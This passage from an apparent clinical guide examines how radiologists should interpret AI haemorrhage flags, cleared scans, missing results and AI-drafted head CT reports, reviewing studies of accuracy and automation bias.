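The newer analysis covers 14,707 emergency head CTs from a three-hospital network in 2024. The investigators reviewed only the 632 scans that a commercial tool had flagged, so they could not measure misses. They also left out scans from 10 p.m. to 7.30 a.m., when the radiologists had no access to the tool. They found 243 false alarms, usually caused by calcium, postoperative change, tumours or artefacts, though the published summary does not give a count for each cause.

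That summary, on Aidoc's website, gives a PPV of 72.2 per cent, which cannot be right. If 243 of 632 flags were false, at most 389 were correct, or about 62 per cent. Somebody probably treated all 632 flags as correct and then added the 243 false ones again, since 632 divided by 875 is 72.2 per cent. The error goes back at least as far as the conference talk that presented the work, since Carey's preview of the talk by Emily Mungovan and colleagues, *Widget helps alleviate false-positive AI results for ICH*, gives the same figure. A companion abstract on the same scans, also on Aidoc's website, counts 383 correct flags, or 61 per cent. That is the figure to use, although the difference of six flags is unexplained.

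According to the companion abstract, 54 of the correct flags were on follow-up scans of bleeds that doctors already knew about, so only 329 of the 632 flags (about 52 per cent) pointed to a new bleed. On a follow-up scan, the radiologist has to compare the scan with the previous images to see whether the bleed has grown, and a flag that shows only that blood is present doesn't help with that.

Radiologists in this network could view the flagged image in a small window without opening the whole scan. They opened scans with new bleeds after an average of 12.9 minutes and false alarms after 16.2 minutes, slightly later than scans with no flag. They seem to have recognised many false alarms from the flagged image and left those scans for later. That is a reasonable way to order the work as long as nobody counts it as reading the scan, because a calcified falx in one image doesn't show whether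 there is a bleed on the other slices.

### Reading a scan that the tool has cleared

The Geneva study most clearly shows what the AI can miss when it clears a scan. The reference standard was the senior radiologist's final report. Residents read the same scans first, without the tool.

| Type of bleed | Scans | Tool's sensitivity | Residents' sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute subdural | 53 | 64.2% | 94.3% |
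| Subacute subdural | 4 | 50.0% | 100% |
| Chronic subdural | 8 | 25.0% | 100% |
| Subarachnoid | 70 | 78.6% | 92.9% |
| Within the brain tissue | 58 | 87.9% | 96.6% |
| Several types together | 130 | 97.7% | 98.5% |

The tool missed 53 bleeds. Nineteen were fresh subdural bleeds 2 to 5 mm thick, mostly along the falx or the tentorium. The largest group of false alarms also occurred along these membranes, so neither a flag nor a clear result is very reliable there. Seven more of the missed bleeds were spots of blood in the brain tissue, 2 to 5 mm across. At Esbjerg, the bleeds that RAPID ICH missed measured up to 6 mm. The product detects suspected bleeds down to 0.4 mL, and a round clot of that volume would be about 9 mm across.

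Blood next to bone is hard to see because both look white at the usual display settings. In *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies*, 48.5 per cent of the bleeds the software missed lay under the skull vault, according to a summary from Aidoc. The radiologist can separate blood from bone by widening the window, which is the range of densities shown as shades of grey. She then follows the inner edge of the skull all the way round.

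Older blood may leave no bright area to find. Over one to three weeks, a clot loses density until it matches the brain (isodense), and later it turns darker. The radiologist has to look for displacement instead, such as grooves that no longer reach the skull or a midline pushed to one side. Isodense collections on both sides can balance each other and leave the midline straight. Fresh blood can also look faint in a patient with severe anaemia. Seyam and colleagues note that the bleeds their tool missed tended to be subacute, and that the final diagnosis drew on scans from other hospitals, which staff had loaded after admission. Asking for those scans early may be the quickest way to find a subacute bleed.

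Subarachnoid blood spreads thinly along the brain's grooves. All the acute subarachnoid bleeds that Seyam and colleagues' tool missed were in grooves near the surface, where a burst aneurysm is seldom the cause of bleeding. But Pedrini and colleagues show a missed bleed in front of the midbrain, in the fluid spaces at the base of the brain, where blood from a burst aneurysm often collects. If a patient has a sudden severe headache, the radiologist should examine those spaces herself, whatever the tool returns.

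Most missed bleeds are small, and some do little harm. In Poitiers, a neuroradiologist and a neurosurgeon gave 10 of the 11 bleeds that the tool missed the lowest grade on a severity scale. The eleventh patient went home after four days of observation. A small missed bleed is more dangerous in a patient on an anticoagulant, because a 3 mm bleed can grow while the patient keeps taking the drug.

Software misses some of the same bleeds that people miss. Residents in Geneva overlooked 12 bleeds, and the tool also missed 6 of them. Four of those six were small subarachnoid bleeds and two were thin subdural ones. The tool missed 16 per cent of bleeds overall, so if its errors were unrelated to the residents' errors, it would have missed about 2 of the 12. An excess this large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such studies. The numbers are small and come from one hospital, but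 they fit poorly with the claim from Moscow that software and radiologists fail on different scans. A clear result is least reassuring for the bleeds that a tired radiologist is most likely to overlook.

After the AI clears a scan, the radiologist's unaided search covers the inner edge of the skull on a wide window, the falx and tentorium in the coronal plane, the grooves on the brain's surface, and the fluid spaces at the base of the brain. The radiologist also checks the lowest parts of the frontal and temporal lobes, where thick bone causes streaks on the image, and the back of the ventricles, the brain's fluid chambers, where blood settles when a patient lies on his back.

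### When the tool returns nothing

A result may be missing because the scanner did not send the images, the server rejected them or was offline, or the answer did not reach the viewing software. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* tracked such losses over 60 days for software that looks for fatty liver. Of 3,178 abdominal CTs that seemed eligible, 2,697 reached the server. The system rejected 1,706 of those on technical grounds, such as slices that were too thick or uneven, and returned results for the other 991, fewer than a third of the scans that had seemed eligible.

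Far fewer head CT scans go without an AI result. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model*, a detector built into the scanner ran on 432 of 435 scans. In Salzburg, 35 of 530 scans had no result because the system was down for maintenance or suspended. In Poitiers, 67 scans, about one in eleven of the adult scans, had no AI report in the viewing software. Mabit and colleagues do not explain why.

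Scans are often rejected for trivial reasons. *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* excluded 10 of 824 head CTs before testing the software. Three had the wrong number of pixels, two cut off part of the head, two were blurred by motion, and the others had uneven slices, a contrast series or metal artefact. A scan with an unusual pixel count looks normal to a radiologist, so she could not tell by looking at it that the software might reject it.

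The display determines whether the radiologist can recognise a missing result. In Poitiers the tool added a page marked "no findings" to each scan it cleared, so a scan with no page meant that something had gone wrong. At Esbjerg the software returned marked images only when it suspected a bleed, so a radiologist could not have told a failed transfer from a clear result. Antulov and colleagues therefore had to count every scan without marked images as negative.

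Treating a missing result as a clear one can be dangerous. A clear result would lower the probability that the drowsy 76-year-old has a bleed from 15 per cent to about 2 per cent. With no result, it stays at 15 per cent, and his scan gets no priority in the worklist. The radiologist should read the scan as if the department had no AI tool, without waiting for a late result, and report the fault to the team that runs the software.

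### When a correct flag is incomplete

In Geneva, 188 of the 331 scans with bleeding had blood at more than one site. The tool flagged 95.2 per cent of these, compared with 69.2 per cent of scans with a single site. It probably did better on scans with several bleeds because detecting any one of them was enough. Pedrini and colleagues point out that a scan would count as correctly flagged even if the software marked just one site. The overlay on a correctly flagged scan may therefore leave most of the blood unmarked.

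*Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection with varying dose* shows the same thing in another product. The experiment used a phantom, a physical model for testing scanners, with three artificial aneurysms. One heat map marked two of them and another marked only one, yet both counted as correct results.

A flag can also be incomplete because the product detects only one kind of finding. Of the 2,153 Geneva scans, doctors had ordered 761 for suspected ischaemic stroke, and only 8.9 per cent of those showed a bleed. For most of these patients, a clear result from a bleed detector doesn't settle whether they have had an ischaemic stroke. The radiologist still has to look for early ischaemic change and for an unusually bright artery, which may contain a clot. She checks whether the fluid spaces around the brainstem have closed, a sign of herniation, in which pressure forces brain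 tissue through an opening in the skull or dura. She also checks the ventricles for hydrocephalus and uses the bone settings to look for fractures.

Products differ in how much of this they cover. Weissflog and colleagues list 19 tools for haemorrhage, only two of which also score early stroke damage. The Qure.ai software in Poitiers had separate algorithms for fractures and for displaced brain. The model in *Effects of a comprehensive brain computed tomography deep learning model* covers many more findings, including strokes in the brainstem and cerebellum and closed fluid spaces at the base of the brain. A radiologist who works at two hospitals may therefore see the same green tick at both but have to search for different findings.

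Radiologists are more likely to miss an abnormality after they have already found one, an effect called satisfaction of search. They may stop early because the first finding seems to explain the patient's symptoms, pay less attention to the remaining slices, or look only for more abnormalities of the same kind. An AI flag supplies that first finding within seconds, and if it is a serious bleed, the radiologist has to interrupt the reading to make a phone call. It is sensible to restart the search from the first slice after the call, because few people remember exactly where they stopped.

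Studies that score whole scans as positive or negative can't show how often a radiologist or an AI tool finds one bleed but misses another. The Geneva residents scored 98.4 per cent on scans with several sites of bleeding, but a resident or tool that found only one of the bleeds would still have been counted as correct.

### A true flag with more to find

In an invented case, a 61-year-old woman has slipped on ice, hit the back of her head and become confused. The AI tool flags her scan, and its heat map covers a bright patch at the front of the left frontal lobe. The radiologist confirms that the result belongs to this scan and that the images are sharp and cover the whole head. On thin slices, the patch measures 65 Hounsfield units and has a faint dark rim of swelling. On coronal images, it lies within the brain, clear of the bone beneath. There are no older scans to compare. The radiologist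 concludes that the patch is a contusion, a bruise of the brain, and that the flag is correct.

A fall onto the back of the head often bruises the front of the brain, because the brain strikes the inside of the skull opposite the point of impact. She therefore looks next at the back of the head, although the heat map shows nothing there. On the bone settings she finds a fracture at the back of the skull. When she widens the window, she sees a bright, lens-shaped area 5 mm thick under the fracture, among streaks from the dense bone. It is an epidural haematoma and not another streak, because it bulges inwards, follows the skull over several slices and keeps its shape in a second plane. A streak would run straight and cross the border between bone and brain.

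The contusion alone might have led only to observation and a repeat scan. But the haematoma lies beside the cerebellum, in a small compartment where even modest growth can press on the brainstem or block the flow of cerebrospinal fluid. She checks that the ventricles are still of normal size, phones the emergency team about both bleeds, and goes through the scan again from the first slice. Her report lists the contusion, the haematoma and the fracture. In an accuracy study, the tool's result would count as a correct flag.

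A compact checklist for any head CT with an AI tool running:

1. Match the result to the patient, scan time and series, and confirm that processing has finished.
2. Check that the tool is meant for this kind of scan and that the images are good enough.
3. For a flag, examine the marked place on thin slices, in a second plane and against older scans. If it is a mimic, ask whether it explains all the brightness and whether it is dangerous itself.
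4. For a clear result, search for thin blood beside bone and along the falx and tentorium, for faint blood in the grooves and basal fluid spaces, and for displacement from an isodense clot.
5. For no result, read the scan promptly without the tool and report the fault.
6. In every case, look for further bleeds, early stroke, herniation, hydrocephalus and fracture.
7. If the findings do not explain the patient's condition, go back to the images.

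## What must be checked in a report that the AI has drafted?

A draft report can easily contain twenty claims about a scan, compared with one from a bleed detector. A draft for the 61-year-old woman who slipped on ice would have to describe her contusion, epidural haematoma and fracture, with their positions and sizes, and then list normal findings such as normal ventricles and a straight midline. The radiologist who signs the report vouches for every statement in it and for the absence of anything else worth reporting.

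### How a scan becomes sentences

A vision-language model has two main parts. An image encoder divides the scan into small blocks and converts them into lists of numbers that represent patterns of brightness and shape. A language model then writes the report a word or part of a word at a time, basing each choice on the encoder's numbers and the text so far. Developers train the model on scans paired with radiologists' reports, so it learns which patterns tend to go with which phrases.

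*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how one such model, which covers only X-rays, was trained. The developers first adapted a language model to radiology reports. They then trained the encoder to match images with their own reports, using about six million examples and wrong answers that increasingly resembled the right ones. Finally, they trained the combined model to answer questions about images. CT is harder because a scan is a volume, and abnormalities usually fill very little of it. *MARCH* (2026), a research system for chest CT, therefore splits each scan into ten anatomical regions before drafting a report.

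*MedScribe* (Orlando, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) argues that models which compress a whole CT volume into one summary often invent findings and tie them poorly to the anatomy. Such a summary could also miss small findings, since a round clot 5 mm across takes up only about one part in 20,000 of the space inside the skull. *Decoupling Perception from Generation for Agentic 3D CT Report Generation* (2026) also attributes errors to learned language habits. In radiology reports, "no acute haemorrhage" is often followed by "no mass effect", so a model may write the second phrase largely because it has just written the first. The result reads fluently whether or not the scan supports it. Both papers deal with chest CT, but the mechanism is not specific to the chest.

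Some models also take in earlier scans and clinical notes, which a draft needs to describe whether a bleed has grown. These inputs can also introduce errors. If the request mentions a known left subdural haematoma, the model could include one in the draft without detecting it on the scan. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) documents a related weakness in models that answer questions about chest X-rays.

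Other drafting products start from a list of findings or from dictation. The European-certified product from a2z Radiology AI detects up to 182 findings across the head and body, and the hospital's reporting software can turn its list into draft text. A finding outside those 182 can't reach the draft this way. Mosaic Reporting, which Mosaic Clinical Technologies sells to American hospitals, starts from the radiologist's own dictation. It sorts her findings into sections and drafts the impression, the short summary that treating doctors often read first. Used this way, the software can garble what she dictated, but it hasn't examined the scan, so a draft that mentions no bleed doesn't confirm that there is none.

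### Why prose is harder to check than a flag

An overlay marks a spot on the image, but a drafted sentence does not. To check "small contusion in the left frontal lobe", the radiologist has to search that region, and to check "no fracture", she has to inspect the whole skull. Negative statements make up most of the report on a nearly normal scan, and they are easy to skim because she has read the same words in hundreds of other reports.

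Omissions are worse because the draft may contain no false sentence to find. If it leaves out the haematoma beside the woman's cerebellum, the radiologist could confirm every line against the images and still sign a report that misses the most dangerous bleed.

The table gives an invented example of each main kind of error, using the same woman's scan.

| Error | What the draft contains | What the radiologist finds |
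|---|---|---|
| Invented finding | "Small haemorrhage in the left ventricle" | Calcium in the choroid plexus, a common mimic |
| Omitted finding | The contusion and fracture, with nothing about the haematoma | A lens-shaped bleed under the fracture |
| Wrong side or location | "Right frontal contusion" | The contusion is on the left |
| Wrong severity or measurement | "Epidural haematoma, 15 mm thick" | It measures 5 mm |
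| False comparison | "Contusion unchanged since the previous scan" | No previous scan exists |
| Contradictory impression | Findings that describe both bleeds, then "No acute intracranial abnormality" | The summary denies the findings above it |

Some errors in a draft are more dangerous than they look. A doctor who reads a mistaken "unchanged" may cancel a repeat scan. A wrong measurement on the first scan also distorts the next comparison. If a 5 mm haematoma is recorded as 15 mm and then grows to 10 mm, it will seem to have shrunk. Drafts can also misstate certainty. Calling a definite bleed "possible", for example, may delay the reversal of an anticoagulant.

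Contradictions between sections also occur in reports that AI did not draft. In *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (2026), checking software flagged mismatches between or within the findings and impression in 80 of 638 reports (12.5 per cent). The share of reports with any flag ranged from 4.8 per cent for one radiologist to 27.5 per cent for another. The flags marked suspected problems, and the software rated only six reports as having a critical one. An editor can introduce a contradiction into a consistent draft by correcting "right" to "left" in the findings and forgetting to change the impression.

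### What studies of other scans show about drafting errors

Most of the evidence on drafting errors comes from imaging of other parts of the body. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) compared five models with radiologists on chest X-rays from an emergency department. One model left out a large pneumothorax (air that has escaped around the lung) that the other models described correctly. On another X-ray, two models and the radiologist all failed to report fluid around both lungs, so those two drafts would not have helped a radiologist who had overlooked it to catch the mistake.

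A drafting model can omit many findings even when its owner considers it promising. SimonMed (2026), an American imaging company, tested a model that drafts chest X-ray reports. The model detected 62.6 per cent of lung nodules before the company retrained it on local scans and 80.8 per cent afterwards. The retrained model still missed about one nodule in five, and its specificity was slightly lower.

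Software can also introduce errors when it only rearranges text and does not interpret images. *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026) describes a language model that rearranged existing reports into templates. Residents found content that the original did not support in 6 of 407 CT reports, about 1.5 per cent. But among the 50 CT reports least similar to the original by score, the main fault was incomplete copying in 32 and invented content in only 3. A radiologist who dictates her findings and lets software arrange them should therefore check mainly for missing content.

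Planting errors in reports gives a better idea of how many a checker finds. *RadMatch* (2026) planted up to seven errors in chest and abdomen reports, and two of four radiologists checked each report without knowing what had been planted. On reports with no planted errors, they logged only 3 errors in 32 readings. On reports with five to seven, they logged an average of 4.2 per reading, so they must have missed some planted errors or decided that they weren't errors.

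These radiologists were asked to look for errors, and many of the reports contained a lot of them. A radiologist checking mostly correct drafts would probably catch a smaller share. Invented findings made up 57 per cent of the logged errors and omissions 9 per cent, but those proportions depend on what the investigators planted, so they don't show which errors real drafts contain. The radiologists judged 71 per cent of the invented findings clinically insignificant, although the investigators had intended every planted error to be significant. The 71 per cent figure is less reassuring for head CT, where an invented bleed could lead a doctor to stop or withhold a patient's anticoagulant.

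Researchers have also built models to write brain CT reports, including *MEPNet* (2025). They often evaluate such models with scores such as CIDEr, which compares the wording of a generated text with that of human-written ones. These scores are a poor guide to safety because "left subdural haematoma" and "right subdural haematoma" differ by only one word, as do "haemorrhage" and "no haemorrhage". A useful evaluation for head CT would count each kind of clinical error and test whether radiologists correct them before signing.

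### Reading the images before the draft

A radiologist should form her own view of the images before she opens the draft, because seeing another answer first can bias her judgement towards it. This may be awkward in software like the system that Mosaic Clinical Technologies describes, where drafted findings go straight into the report with no separate window. She may have to keep the report hidden while she reads the images.

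For the woman who fell, the radiologist reads the request, confirms that the images are complete, and searches them as she would without a draft. She briefly notes what she finds: left frontal contusion, occipital fracture, 5 mm epidural. A written note is better than memory, which she might unconsciously adjust to agree with the draft. If the haematoma needs a phone call, she calls the emergency team now, without waiting for the report to be finished.

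She then opens the draft and looks for her own findings in it, which is the quickest way to spot an omission. Next, she locates each of the draft's positive findings on the images, checks the side, and repeats any measurement that could affect treatment. If the draft describes a bleed she didn't see, she treats the description as a prompt to examine that location. If the draft makes a comparison with an earlier scan, she opens that scan herself and checks its date, because the model may have used an older scan than the one that matters.

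The radiologist checks the negative statements next. If she has not looked at the bone settings, she either goes back and looks or deletes "no fracture." She reads the impression last, after correcting the findings, as if she were the emergency doctor who will read only that part. It must name both bleeds, with the more dangerous one first.

This order follows from how the errors arise, and its main drawback is that it gives up some of the promised time saving. Mosaic Clinical Technologies reports that efficiency on CT rose by more than 27 per cent among radiologists who had read at least 50 AI drafts. If efficiency means scans per hour, that would take a little under two minutes off an eight-and-a-half-minute reading of a normal head CT. Radiologists could save that time by dictating less or by looking at the scan less, and an efficiency figure can't distinguish the two. The head of emergency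 radiology at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago said in Mint's *Hospitals are a proving ground for what AI can do* that drafts had cut his time on an X-ray report from as little as 75 seconds to about 45, which could also reflect less dictation or less looking.

Mosaic Clinical Technologies monitors how often radiologists keep or change drafted findings and how long they take to sign, partly to detect over-reliance. Signing time matters because a radiologist may leave a draft unchanged whether she has verified it or barely read it. However, a long signing time doesn't necessarily mean she checked the draft carefully, since she may have been interrupted.

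### How far use has gone by late 2026

Mosaic Clinical Technologies says that by 22 October 2026 its models had drafted reports on nearly 8 million exams for radiologists at its parent company, Radiology Partners. About 6.3 million were X-rays. The rest were CT scans, including head CTs, for which the company gives no separate count. The models draft more than 37,000 reports a day. This is a different figure from the 100,000 exams a day that radiologists report in the dictation-based Mosaic Reporting.

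The models are still investigational in the United States. Several companies have announced a "breakthrough device designation" from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which speeds up the agency's handling of a promising product but does not clear it for use. Aidoc (2026) received one in June for First Read, its drafting software. That designation covers four life-threatening findings on chest X-rays, not head CT. Cognita, Mosaic's AI laboratory, received one in March, also for chest X-rays. Harrison.ai announced another in November. Its release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), notes that only 16 per cent of breakthrough devices have gained marketing authorisation. In the European Union, however, hospitals can buy the a2z product for adult head CT.

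### What the companies' detection figures measure

Mosaic Clinical Technologies claims that its models improved detection by about 40 per cent on average. The company tested how well they detected 50 conditions on 237,905 old exams that radiologists had read without AI. Panels of radiologists reviewed a random subset of the cases in which the AI's draft, the original report or both contained a finding. The panels didn't know which source a finding came from, which is a strength of the design.

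The "enhanced detection rate" measures how many confirmed findings the models added. For fractures on head CT, it was 73.4 per cent. The company presumably divides by the number of findings in the original reports, because the highest rate for any CT condition was 109.6 per cent, and a share of all true findings could not exceed 100 per cent. If so, the drafts contained about 73 more head fractures for every 100 that radiologists had reported.

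The enhanced detection rate doesn't count fractures that the drafts missed. It would be 73 per cent whether the drafts omitted 10 of the radiologists' 100 fractures or 60. It also excludes false findings and any fracture that both the draft and the radiologist missed. Some of the extra fractures may have been old or trivial ones that the radiologist saw and chose not to mention. The rate, like the aneurysm result at Northwell, measures what the original radiologists could have gained, because they never saw the drafts. The company's published highlights include no rate for haemorrhage.

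Its error figures are more relevant to a radiologist checking a draft. Reviewers found 91.2 per cent of chest X-ray drafts free of errors, compared with 83.0 per cent of the original reports. If that is right, the drafts were more accurate than the radiologists' own reports, but about one in eleven still needed correcting. For CT, the company says only that clinically significant errors were no more common in the drafts than in the original reports.

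Harrison.ai provides rare figures on abnormalities that both the radiologist and the AI miss. Across 14 kinds of finding that call for action, its drafts contained on average 63 per cent of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. The drafts also missed the other 37 per cent, which could have been found only by looking at the images again, more closely.

Aidoc's First Read study comes closer to measuring oversight, because it assessed reports that radiologists had completed with the AI drafts available. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) carries the company's announcement of 30 November, which calls the study preliminary. The study covered more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases. Specialist radiologists rated each report without knowing whether its author had used First Read. The announcement calls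 this a "peer-review study", which in radiology means that colleagues re-examine each other's reports and doesn't imply that a journal has vetted the research.

On CT, reviewers found discrepancies likely to matter clinically in 2.4 per cent of reports written with First Read and 4.4 per cent of those written without it. Aidoc describes this as a 45 per cent reduction, which means one fewer report with such a discrepancy in every 50. On chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3 and 4.8 per cent. The comparison is fair only if similar radiologists read similar scans in both groups, and reviewers who see the finished report may also overlook what it omits. Aidoc does not report head CT separately from other CT, so the benefit on head scans could be larger, smaller or absent.

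## Does seeing the AI's answer change what radiologists report?

Once a radiologist has seen the AI's flag, she cannot know what she would have reported without it. Researchers therefore have to compare her reports with those she makes on another day without the AI, or with those of colleagues who did not see its answer. Results differ widely. In some experiments, wrong AI answers reduced the number of correct answers readers gave by nearly half or more. In a live comparison of almost 10,000 head CTs, however, radiologists were about equally accurate with and without the tool.

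### Following a wrong answer or ignoring a right one

Automation bias takes two forms, which psychologists call errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, the radiologist accepts a false alarm. Suppose the tool flags the scan of the 76-year-old who fell, but the bright band it marks is only a thickened falx. The radiologist would have passed over the band on her own, but because of the flag she reports a possible subdural bleed, and his doctors reverse an anticoagulant he needs. In an error of omission, the tool clears a scan that contains a bleed, and the radiologist searches less thoroughly than usual and misses it.

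Researchers call the opposite mistake, dismissing a correct flag, underreliance or disuse. Radiologists in Moscow may have made this mistake with the 12 bleeds they missed despite correct flags.

A wrong report after a wrong AI answer doesn't prove automation bias, because the reader might have made the same mistake alone. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without an AI model, four weeks apart. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and in 93 of those the pathologist gave the same wrong answer. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist was also wrong without the model, so only 12 diagnoses went from correct without the model to wrong with it.

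Those 12 are still a large share of the readings in which bias could have occurred. In the other 27 readings, the pathologists did not follow the model's wrong answer. Even if they were right without the model in all 27, it misled them in 12 of the 39 readings (31 per cent) where they could reach the correct diagnosis alone.

### Accepting a false alarm

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest test of false alarms in brain imaging. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms on 20 MR angiograms, which are MRI scans of the arteries. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with marks from a commercial AI tool and once without. In ten of the scans, the tool had marked at least one normal structure, such as a looping vessel, as an aneurysm. The radiologists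 did not know how many marks were false, and they had to look at the marked images first. They rated each stretch of artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm).

The table gives their answers for the false findings, with 30 ratings in each group.

| Readers (three in each group) | Rated "certainly no aneurysm", without AI → with AI | Advised a follow-up MRI | Average reading time per scan |
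|---|---|---|---|
| Residents with 6 to 12 months of neuroradiology | 19 → 7 | 9 → 21 | 228 → 164 seconds |
| Qualified radiologists | 18 → 14 | 7 → 9 | 157 → 126 seconds |
| Qualified neuroradiologists | 19 → 19 | 8 → 6 | 154 → 118 seconds |

The false marks clearly influenced the residents, who would have sent more than twice as many patients for an unnecessary MRI. The smaller changes in the other two groups could easily be due to chance. The neuroradiologists read 23 per cent faster with the tool, so a reader can save time without adopting its mistakes. But each group had only three people, so one unusually sceptical or trusting reader could have changed the group's result.

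The residents also gained the most, detecting 69 per cent of the real aneurysms without the tool and all of them with it. Their willingness to believe its marks therefore led to both the extra detections and the unnecessary MRIs.

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues reported a larger effect in mammography. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes their study, in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Twelve of the mammograms came with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

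These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they do not show how the readers would have done with no suggestion. Neighbouring BI-RADS categories also differ by degree, so moving a rating up or down by one is probably easier than reporting blood where one sees none. The same readers might therefore have resisted a false flag on a head CT more often.

People also follow bad advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an earlier experiment in which a team led by Susanne Gaube gave readers advice written by humans and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. Some of what looks like trust in machines may therefore be a general tendency to be influenced by another opinion.

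### Looking less after a clear result

Kim and colleagues did not test what happens when the AI misses an aneurysm, but a more recent mammography experiment, *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, did test AI misses. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. According to Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), the experiment used 60 mammograms, including 14 on which the AI had missed a cancer and 14 on which it had raised a false alarm.

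AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent to 39 per cent when the AI wrongly cleared a cancer. If each of the 14 mammograms contained one cancer, a typical reader found 10 alone and 5 or 6 with the AI. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at the cancers less often and for less time with the AI, so at least part of the drop came from not examining them properly.

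A radiologist can check a false flag against the image because it points her to a specific place, but a false clear result gives her nowhere specific to check. If she then looks less carefully at the whole scan, nothing alerts her to it. Long experience evidently did not prevent this among the breast screeners.

### Experiments on head CT

*Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)*, by Novak, Shah and colleagues (2026), describes a recent experiment with 150 emergency head CTs. The readers were ten general radiologists, fifteen emergency clinicians and five radiographers, who operate the scanners. Two neuroradiologists had judged that 98 of the scans showed a critical abnormality, such as bleeding, a fracture or signs of a stroke. Everybody first read all the scans without AI. At least two weeks later, they read them again with the results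 of qER, Qure.ai's software, which listed its findings and marked them on the slices.

With the software, average sensitivity for critical abnormalities rose from 82.8 to 89.7 per cent, and specificity fell from 84.5 to 78.9 per cent. The average reader found about 7 more of the 98 abnormal scans and wrongly called about 3 more of the 52 normal ones abnormal. The trade-off would look worse in an ordinary emergency department, where a smaller share of scans is abnormal. If that share were 10 per cent and the same changes held, readers would find about 7 more abnormal scans in every 1,000 scans and wrongly call about 50 more normal ones abnormal.

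Novak and colleagues conclude that the marks made readers more likely to call a scan abnormal but no better at telling abnormal scans from normal ones, and that readers did not dismiss enough of the false marks. That fits the overall results but not those for haemorrhage. For haemorrhage, the area under the curve, which measures how well readers separate scans with the finding from scans without it across all thresholds, rose from 0.853 to 0.956. The software seems to have helped readers identify haemorrhage but led them to report false positives for other findings, because it performed worse on those.

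The tool found only 58 per cent of bleeds within the brain tissue, and readers were no better at finding these with it than without it. General radiologists' detection of haemorrhage rose only slightly, from 93.9 to 95.4 per cent, and seniority made no clear difference to the AI's effect. The design somewhat favours the software because every reader had already seen the scans once before using it. Qure.ai helped fund the work, and some of its employees were co-authors.

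In an earlier head CT experiment, dismissing correct AI advice harmed participants' performance more than accepting wrong advice did. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which showed 50 cases to 125 radiologists, other doctors and trainees in 10 countries in 2023. Each participant decided three times whether a patient had ICH: without AI, with only the AI's prediction, and with a prediction and annotations on the images. Participants who dismissed correct advice were often uncertain. Annotations made participants more willing to accept correct advice, especially on difficult scans that contained a bleed, but did not save time.

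The total harm from overreliance and underreliance depends on how often the AI is right. If nine predictions in ten are correct, readers have nine chances to ignore good advice for every chance to follow bad advice. Underreliance can then do more harm overall, even if readers are more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. The participants' average age was 28.5, so many probably had less reason than a senior radiologist to prefer their own judgement.

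*Calibrating Reliance* found a similar reluctance to follow AI advice in other fields. It tested more than 300 medical professionals on six kinds of task, including knee MRI and heart tracings. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The advice raised their average accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and wrongly ignoring it was a more common and serious problem than wrongly following it.

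On head CT, underreliance on AI can lose a sizeable benefit. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, the first radiologist missed 24 bleeds that at least one of three tools flagged, out of 176 bleeds in 3,902 scans. A second radiologist found 16 of those 24. A department with only one reader per scan would benefit from these flags only if that reader believed them.

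Automation bias is hard to observe when the AI tool is very accurate. In *Development and evaluation of a deep learning-assisted diagnostic support system*, five radiographers read 100 head CTs with and without AI. All five improved at recognising bleeds within the brain tissue when they used the AI, but none did as well as the AI alone. The AI made so few errors in the test that the results could hardly show whether the readers would have followed a bad tool.

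### Almost 10,000 scans in live practice

Savage, Tanwar and colleagues compared live reading with and without AI in *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage*. Neuroradiologists and emergency radiologists at the University of Alabama at Birmingham read head CTs without AI for seven weeks in 2021, and later with Aidoc's haemorrhage tool for just over nine weeks. The tool flagged suspected bleeds in a small pop-up window.

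| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 3,716 | 6,238 |
| Scans with ICH | 735 | 1,368 |
| Radiologists' sensitivity | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| Radiologists' specificity | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Average report turnaround, scans with ICH | 147.1 minutes | 149.9 minutes |

Only the fall in specificity was statistically significant. With AI, radiologists falsely reported bleeding on five more of every 1,000 scans without a bleed. They made about 34 false reports in the second period, compared with about 10 at the earlier rate. The abstract gives a PPV of 99.7 per cent with AI, which is too high for that many false reports. The PPV is probably a misprint, because the overall accuracy of 99.2 per cent fits the lower specificity. Savage and colleagues concluded that the results do "not support use of AI assistance for ICH detection".

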